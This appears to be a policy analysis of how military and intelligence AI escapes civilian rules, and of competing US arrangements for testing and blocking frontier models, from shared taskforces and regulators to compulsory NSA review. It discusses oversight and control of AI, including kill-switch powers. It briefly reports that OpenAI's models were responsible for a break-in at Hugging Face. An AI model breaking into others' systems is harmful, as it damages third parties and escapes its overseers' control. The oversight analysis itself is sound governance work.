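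Hours before Anthropic released its lattice papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. They wanted lawmakers to be able to question Anthropic, OpenAI and officials from CISA, NIST and the DNI's office together.

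## Which AI systems escape civilian rules because they serve defence or intelligence?

A defence ministry that uses an AI model to analyse drone video is exempt from many of the rules that bind a tax office using the same model. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States all exclude such uses from their main civilian AI rules. The law of war and human rights law generally still apply, but they contain little detail on how officials must test software, document it or report its faults. Those duties depend mainly on the rules each government sets for its own armed forces and intelligence services.

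### The wording of the exemptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices and sets stricter duties for riskier uses. Under Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, explains that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force.

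The Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes, so a company that sells one system to both armies and police forces has to comply. According to the recital, a military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily, and the new user must then make it comply. Recitals are not binding on their own, but the article supports this reading because it exempts a system only "in so far" as its purpose is military or national security.

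The exemption is less clear in two other respects. First, it mentions only AI systems, whereas the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which companies build such systems. Read literally, the exemption may therefore not cover a model supplied only to armies, though governments could still invoke the treaties. Second, national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments ordering telecoms companies to hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security.

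The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius. A state need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention fully excludes matters of national defence. The drafters took the defence wording from the organisation's founding statute, according to an explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), so it does not reflect a particular judgement about AI. The report adds that ordinary policing remains covered unless national security is at stake.

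Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", which is a little too strong because the clause has conditions. But these mostly repeat obligations that states already had. An intelligence service that meets them can still ignore the convention's own requirements on transparency and oversight.

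The main American rules on AI in civilian agencies exempt AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that grew out of the 1980s dispute over computer standards. The rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks properly, and keep an inventory of their AI uses. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements* (2025) notes that a companion memo on buying AI has the same exclusion, as did President Biden's versions of both memos.

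The American exemption depends on what the system does. A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay should fall under the civilian rules, but the same chatbot inside a targeting system does not. The Pentagon also gets some latitude on systems the rules do cover. Like other large departments, it must publish an AI strategy, but it can leave out its most important current and planned uses of AI.

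### What Memorandum 11 put in place

Biden issued separate rules for national security AI in October 2024. They banned certain uses, identified others that needed more scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. Memorandum 11 cancelled them on 5 June 2026 and ordered three new documents by 3 September.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI in national security systems | Set rules for governing AI and reporting on its use, as consistent with the civilian rules as is appropriate | Unclear whether officials have issued it |
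| Update of the directive on autonomous weapons | Keep up with AI's capabilities and protect the chain of command | Not public by late September; the 2023 version applies until officials replace it |
| Classified annex | Deal with sensitive national security issues | Contents secret; unclear whether officials have issued it |

The first document matters most for everyday use, because it could restore some of what Biden's rules required. Until it takes effect, nothing replaces the government-wide list of banned uses in those rules. The memorandum itself forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because it repeats existing law. According to the White House text, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

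The memorandum is more specific about what the government needs from its suppliers. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though an agency head can waive this for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that these policies will become contract requirements. If so, they may have more practical force than the promises about civil liberties, because a company that breaks its contract can lose money.

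EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that agencies now have little guidance on protecting people's rights. It also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too. Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and approves of holding commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he doubts that many people trust this White House to follow through. Horowitz is right that the two memoranda share many aims, but agencies can ignore an aim more easily than a list of forbidden uses.

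Some departments have detailed rules of their own. Pentagon programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to anything critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, which covers its intelligence offices and national security systems, forbids staff to arrest or search anyone solely because of an AI output. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive the directive's requirements, including its bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

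### The directive on autonomous weapons

The most developed American rules concern weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

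The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapon systems does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Software that only recommends targets to a person does not meet that definition.

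This distinction already matters in practice. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That averages about one every minute and a half, though many analysts may have shared the work. If a person approved each strike, the chatbot was probably not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if that person had little time to check its suggestions.

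CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software itself as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. CSIS's case is stronger where operators routinely accept the software's suggestions, because a bad recommendation can then kill the same people as a bad decision by an autonomous drone. But requiring senior approval for every program that sorts battlefield data would be slow and mostly pointless. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates people or places for attack.

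It is unclear whether the revised directive will tighten or loosen limits. A draft United Nations framework on autonomous weapons required people to review AI-selected targets, but American and Russian diplomats removed that requirement in September. The framework was not binding, and a government may reject an international rule while keeping a similar one at home. Still, the removal does not suggest that the administration wants tighter limits.

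### One model, three users

A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public in the EU must write technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model, according to EU-OSHA's summary of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see the documentation. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also report serious incidents to that office. The regulator and the company's customers therefore have a fair chance of learning about a fault in the model.

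Next, a member state's defence ministry adapts the model to find particular people in drone video. The adapted system is exempt from the Act, though the company still has its duties under the Act for the public model. National law determines who may inspect the ministry's version, usually military testers, state auditors and a parliamentary committee. If the system is part of a weapon, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which binds every EU member, also requires the state to check whether its use would be lawful.

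Suppose the ministry's testers discover that the underlying model reports confident matches even when a face is too blurred to recognise. The Act does not require them to tell the company, and their report may be secret. A bank using the same model to check customers' identities would not learn of the fault, which is an example of split information. Governments chose to exempt military systems, but they probably did not intend to keep banks from learning about faults in a public product.

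Finally, the ministry lends its system to a city police force, which uses it to search recorded street video for a robbery suspect. The Act applies again, and the police have to make the system comply, which may be difficult if the ministry withholds its documentation. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life* quotes a researcher who finds the line between civilian and military AI increasingly blurred, partly because some companies supply both armies and police forces.

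Searching for a face in this way is a high-risk use, which normally requires testing, records and human oversight. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed those duties for this kind of system until 2 December 2027. Until then, the police have to obey the Act's bans and data protection law, and a data protection authority can inspect what they do. Even then, police will register such systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. Statewatch's *Cop out* criticises the Act's exemptions for police and border agencies more generally.

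If the suspect were a terrorist, the police might argue that the search served national security and was therefore exempt. The article would allow that argument in principle, because the exemption depends on the purpose and not on which body uses the system.

In the United States, the same model would pass through a different set of rules.

| Step | Main rules | Who may inspect | Who would learn of a fault |
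|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells the model to the public | No general federal duty to test it; some states require large developers to report serious incidents | Federal testers, if the company agrees | The company, and the testers if they find it |
| The Pentagon adapts it for drone video | Memorandum 11 and Pentagon rules; the weapons directive if it becomes part of a weapon | Pentagon testers, the inspector general, GAO and committees of Congress | The Pentagon, and others if it tells them |
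| The Pentagon lends it to federal border officers | M-25-21, unless it still counts as part of a national security system; Homeland Security's own directive | Homeland Security's AI officials and inspector general, GAO and Congress | Homeland Security; the Pentagon and the company only if someone tells them |
| The Pentagon lends it to a city police force | The Constitution, and state and local law | Whoever state or local law allows | The police, and perhaps a defendant's lawyer at trial |

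M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so the last loan could give the model to police who have no AI-specific rules. The border loan is better regulated, but someone still has to decide whether the borrowed system counts as a national security system. The Pentagon's loan of a laser to border officers in January 2026 caused confusion over who had to coordinate with the aviation regulator. A borrowed AI model could cause similar confusion over who has to test it.

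### The case for the exemptions

Military secrecy is often justified. If an army published the conditions in which its software fails to recognise a tank, an enemy could use them to hide its tanks. Even telling a supplier about a fault can be risky, because the supplier may have foreign staff or poor security.

Sovereignty is also a good argument for the exemption. Member states have never given the EU control over their armies or intelligence services, and they would probably have rejected an AI law that let EU officials inspect these bodies. National parliaments and courts can also hold them to account in ways an EU regulator cannot.

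Systems exempt from civilian AI rules are still subject to other laws. An army that launches an attack it cannot direct at a military target breaks the law of war, whether or not it uses AI. In states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, surveillance must have a legal basis and be proportionate, even when an intelligence service carries it out. Courts have sometimes enforced these rules against governments.

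But secrecy does not justify exempting these systems from inspection, because inspectors with security clearances can examine them. The law of war also applies mainly to the result of an attack. It forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how often a targeting model may confuse a bus with a troop carrier, or who must measure that error rate before soldiers use the model. Without the error rate, a commander cannot properly judge whether an attack is lawful.

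### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, makes the best-known argument for stronger checks in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first black box is the secrecy that keeps the public from seeing how security agencies make decisions. The second is AI itself, because even its users often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

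Overseers can still examine some secret decisions. A senator with a clearance can ask an intelligence analyst why she put a man on a target list and request the evidence. But if the analyst relied on a model that nobody can fully explain, she may be unable to give a complete answer, even in a closed session. Outside researchers often find faults in public models by testing them, but they cannot test classified ones.

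Human judgement is opaque too, and analysts can invent reasons for a decision afterwards. A model has the advantage that testers can run it thousands of times on cases with known answers, but this helps only if the testers have enough skill, access and independence. Memorandum 11 moves testing inside the national security agencies. In his analysis with Horowitz, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen writes that the memorandum's standards will be only as good as the means of verifying them.

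### The bodies that are supposed to check

In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six principles for responsible AI, which include monitoring AI systems in use. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

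The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, which is too few to estimate how common these problems are. Most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. But the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions, and the division that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon told GAO it was unlikely to fill the rest. Still, the survey shows that auditors can examine military AI and publish useful findings without exposing how the weapons work.

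The Pentagon's independent test office is meant to catch problems before troops receive a system. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office reduced to 46 staff, about half its previous size. A Senate defence bill would also let a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would understand its weapons well, but it would also have an interest in seeing them pass.

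Inspectors general can investigate from inside a department and usually have access to classified files. But the defence secretary can stop his department's inspector general from auditing matters that involve sensitive operations or intelligence, though he must explain this to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued, so their successors know that a president can remove them quickly.

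Congress has the strongest powers, because its committees can hold secret hearings, withhold money and change the law. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of Memorandum 11 into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons last summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

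Committees also need information from the companies, which often understand a model better than the officials using it. An order Trump signed on 20 November makes that information harder to get. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, federal contractors must immediately tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal discussions from Congress. If a committee asked an AI company about a fault in a classified system, the company would have to tell the White House at once, and the administration could tell it to withhold part of the answer.

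## Which arrangements could join up the oversight of AI?

The US government could organise its testing of AI models in several ways. It already has a taskforce of agencies, Britain has a stronger testing institute that it could copy, and members of Congress have proposed a civilian regulator and compulsory review by the NSA. These options can be compared by who decides what happens to a model, who sees the test results, who can compel a developer to cooperate, and who checks the testers.

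### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The other founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

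The taskforce's members lend specialists and equipment. They design new tests, assess risks together and attack models in exercises to find weaknesses. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological dangers as well as hacking, so it is much broader than the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. A biologist and an NSA hacker can examine the same model, so the taskforce is a good way to bring together information that would otherwise stay split among testers.

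But the taskforce can't make anyone act on what it finds. NIST says CAISI's agreements with developers support "voluntary product improvements", so a company can read a worrying result and release the model anyway. Officials can ignore the results too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export order took it offline in June. The results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 even though it was a founding member of TRAINS, so the taskforce evidently did not protect its members from each other's decisions.

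NIST presented the taskforce as carrying out a memorandum by President Biden, which is a weak basis now that his successor has cancelled much of his AI policy. The public has also seen little of the taskforce's work since the White House stopped CAISI from publishing. Weak outside scrutiny matters less while the taskforce cannot block a model, but it would matter a great deal if Congress gave it that power.

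### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body that does much the same work as CAISI with far more money, though published comparisons of their budgets differ. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer reported in the summer that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

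Both budget ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. The eightfold ratio uses a CAISI budget of $10 million, while the sixfold ratio uses Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026. Transformer included half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

The funding seems to have produced results. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is not conclusive, because the companies chose what to publish and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

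AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. A developer can refuse to give it a model, and the leading developers are American, so even a British law requiring access might only keep a model off the British market. AISI's influence comes mostly from its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. Through AISI, British cyber officials could use Mythos while CISA was still waiting for access.

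An institute that depends on personal connections can lose influence when those people leave. Leung's two jobs also put the testers close to a prime minister who may want to attract AI companies. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute, but Parliament could ask about a suppressed finding only if it knew the finding existed.

The United States could match the budget more easily than the connections, but Congress has found even that difficult. In late June some members of the House Science Committee tried to authorise more than $20 million for CAISI. According to Transformer, a procedural rule held them to $20 million, the ceiling another committee had set.

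### Three bills for a civilian regulator

American oversight of AI still depends heavily on companies' promises. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September that relied largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. The White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

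Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
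| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |

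The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a power to block models might work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then order the model suspended, and Congress receives every order. A catastrophe means roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

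The same version made these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent the NSA and the Commerce Department's export office from responding separately to the same danger. Commerce could still restrict a model for other reasons, such as an ordinary export violation.

Trahan's summary gives the intelligence agencies no role in any of this, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in the other two bills. A civilian regulator would be more independent without them, but it might not learn which hacking techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the regulator could not use its emergency power against the NSA's lawful use of a model.

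Another weakness is the threshold. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the regulator may raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover those models, and once again no one will be assigned to check them.

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers. Under the July text, the largest developers have to hire their own, which gives the verifier a reason to please its customer. The text counters this by allowing a verifier's licence to be revoked if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. GAO would also report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

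Private verification may be an unnecessary complication while there are so few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent. In July, the White House was considering a different arrangement, an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

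The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

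When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Such an evaluator, with access to OpenAI's test records, might have linked the models to the break-in sooner. But evaluators who depend on a company's staff for information, and perhaps hope to work there later, may become too trusting. Agencies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators between companies.

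The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of their development. This would give one body responsibility for AI systems that help build their successors. A narrower bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct CAISI to monitor such systems. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, which is a long time in this industry.

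### An intelligence agency in charge

Under Trump's order, the NSA's director already makes the final determination on covered models, but developers do not have to take part. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make the NSA's review compulsory. Their bill, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to show the NSA their models and safety tests before release, and generally to carry out its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and other bodies.

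Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a strong objection to relying on private verifiers alone, but it does not show that the NSA must lead, because government evaluators in a civilian agency can also hold clearances. The bill would extend reviews beyond hacking to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. This would make an agency responsible for that work, but one with little expertise in biology or chemistry.

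The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend that by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a similar deadline in a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, arguing that the requirement would be only as strong as the testers' capacity. For example, an agency with three teams, each taking 30 days per review, could finish about 36 reviews a year. If five developers each submitted a model every month, about 24 of the 60 models would not get a full review. An extension would postpone this problem but would not add any testers.

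Secrecy is the other difficulty. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Many of the people who protect American infrastructure will not know what the threshold is or how the NSA applies it. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish at least some of their criteria and outsiders can later examine the records. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust a certificate from the NSA.

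Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government is able to detect. But Congress could require several things that would not reveal it:

- a public report twice a year on how many models the NSA reviewed, what kinds of danger it found and how often developers followed its advice
- full results for the commerce committees as well as the intelligence committees
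- an audit by GAO of whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently
- a duty to tell CISA promptly about any finding that affects civilian networks

The last of these would probably help a hospital most, because CISA could warn the hospital without explaining how the NSA found the flaw. None of them would remove the NSA's conflict of interest.

### One lead body or several?

Supporters of a single lead body can argue that someone must be responsible for the decision. Before the attempted airliner bombing of 2009, no agency considered itself responsible for combining the intelligence reports. A developer whose model has just broken into another company's systems needs to know which office to call, and that office needs the authority to act. Skilled testers are also scarce, and if four agencies each hire a few, none may have enough to examine a model properly.

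Congress could easily divide oversight instead by passing several popular bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. If Congress passed it together with the MONITOR Act, one department could approve a model and another could order its developer to switch it off. Homeland Security's new power still might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

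Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes furthest towards a single oversight body. It would create a National AI Charter Authority to approve smaller AI companies, supervise compliance and manage federal testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

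The best argument for having several oversight bodies is that any single one will have blind spots and competing interests. The NSA benefits from models that are good at hacking. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that this is why some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State department. A single tester would also have nobody else to correct its mistakes. The vulnerabilities credited to AISI are modest evidence that a second tester finds things the first missed, though only if the two use different methods.

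It helps to have several bodies test AI models with their own methods and one body responsible for deciding whether to block a model. Congress could name that body, let the others test, and require it to answer their written objections within a fixed time. The others should be able to take unresolved disputes to Congress, but they should not have a veto, because that would give them another way to block joint action.

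A civilian regulator in the Commerce Department would probably be a better lead agency than the NSA, because it can explain more of its decisions in public and defend them in open court. Commerce's record is a concern, though, because its export order cut off the NSA in June. The lead agency would need staff with security clearances, a legal right to the NSA's findings and a duty to warn other agencies before it restricts a model they use.

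| Arrangement | Unassigned task | Split information | Blocked joint action | Conflicting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS | Covers many dangers, but nobody has to act on the results | Reduces it among members | Leaves it, because developers can refuse | Leaves it |
| An American version of AISI | Reduces it if the budget grows too | Reduces it between testers and cyber defenders | Leaves it, because developers can refuse | Leaves it |
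| Commerce regulator, as in the three bills | Largely closes it for the models covered | May create it between civilian and intelligence testers | Stops developers from refusing, but the NSA could withhold help | Closes much of it if no other body can block a model for the same reason |
| Compulsory NSA review | Closes it on paper, but gives the NSA work outside its expertise | Creates it between the NSA and civilian users | Stops developers from refusing | Leaves Commerce free to restrict a model the NSA has cleared |
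| One civilian decider with several testers | Closes it if the law names a tester for each danger | Closes much of it if the law requires sharing | May cause delay while the lead answers objections | Closes it if the lead has to warn other agencies |

### Congress's own divided mandates

All these arrangements rely on Congress to supervise the bodies that oversee AI, and its committees protect their own jurisdictions too. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first put most of their AI proposals into one 269-page draft. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into eleven bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Responsibility for the resulting agencies could be just as divided. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, GAO would send its reports on verifiers to the House and Senate commerce committees,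 while the NSA would still answer mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees.

A select committee on AI could bring the two sides together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

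Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, AP reports, and could veto a compulsory scheme. The Democrats will hold about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all agreed, overriding a veto would take about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The three bills for a Commerce regulator have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.
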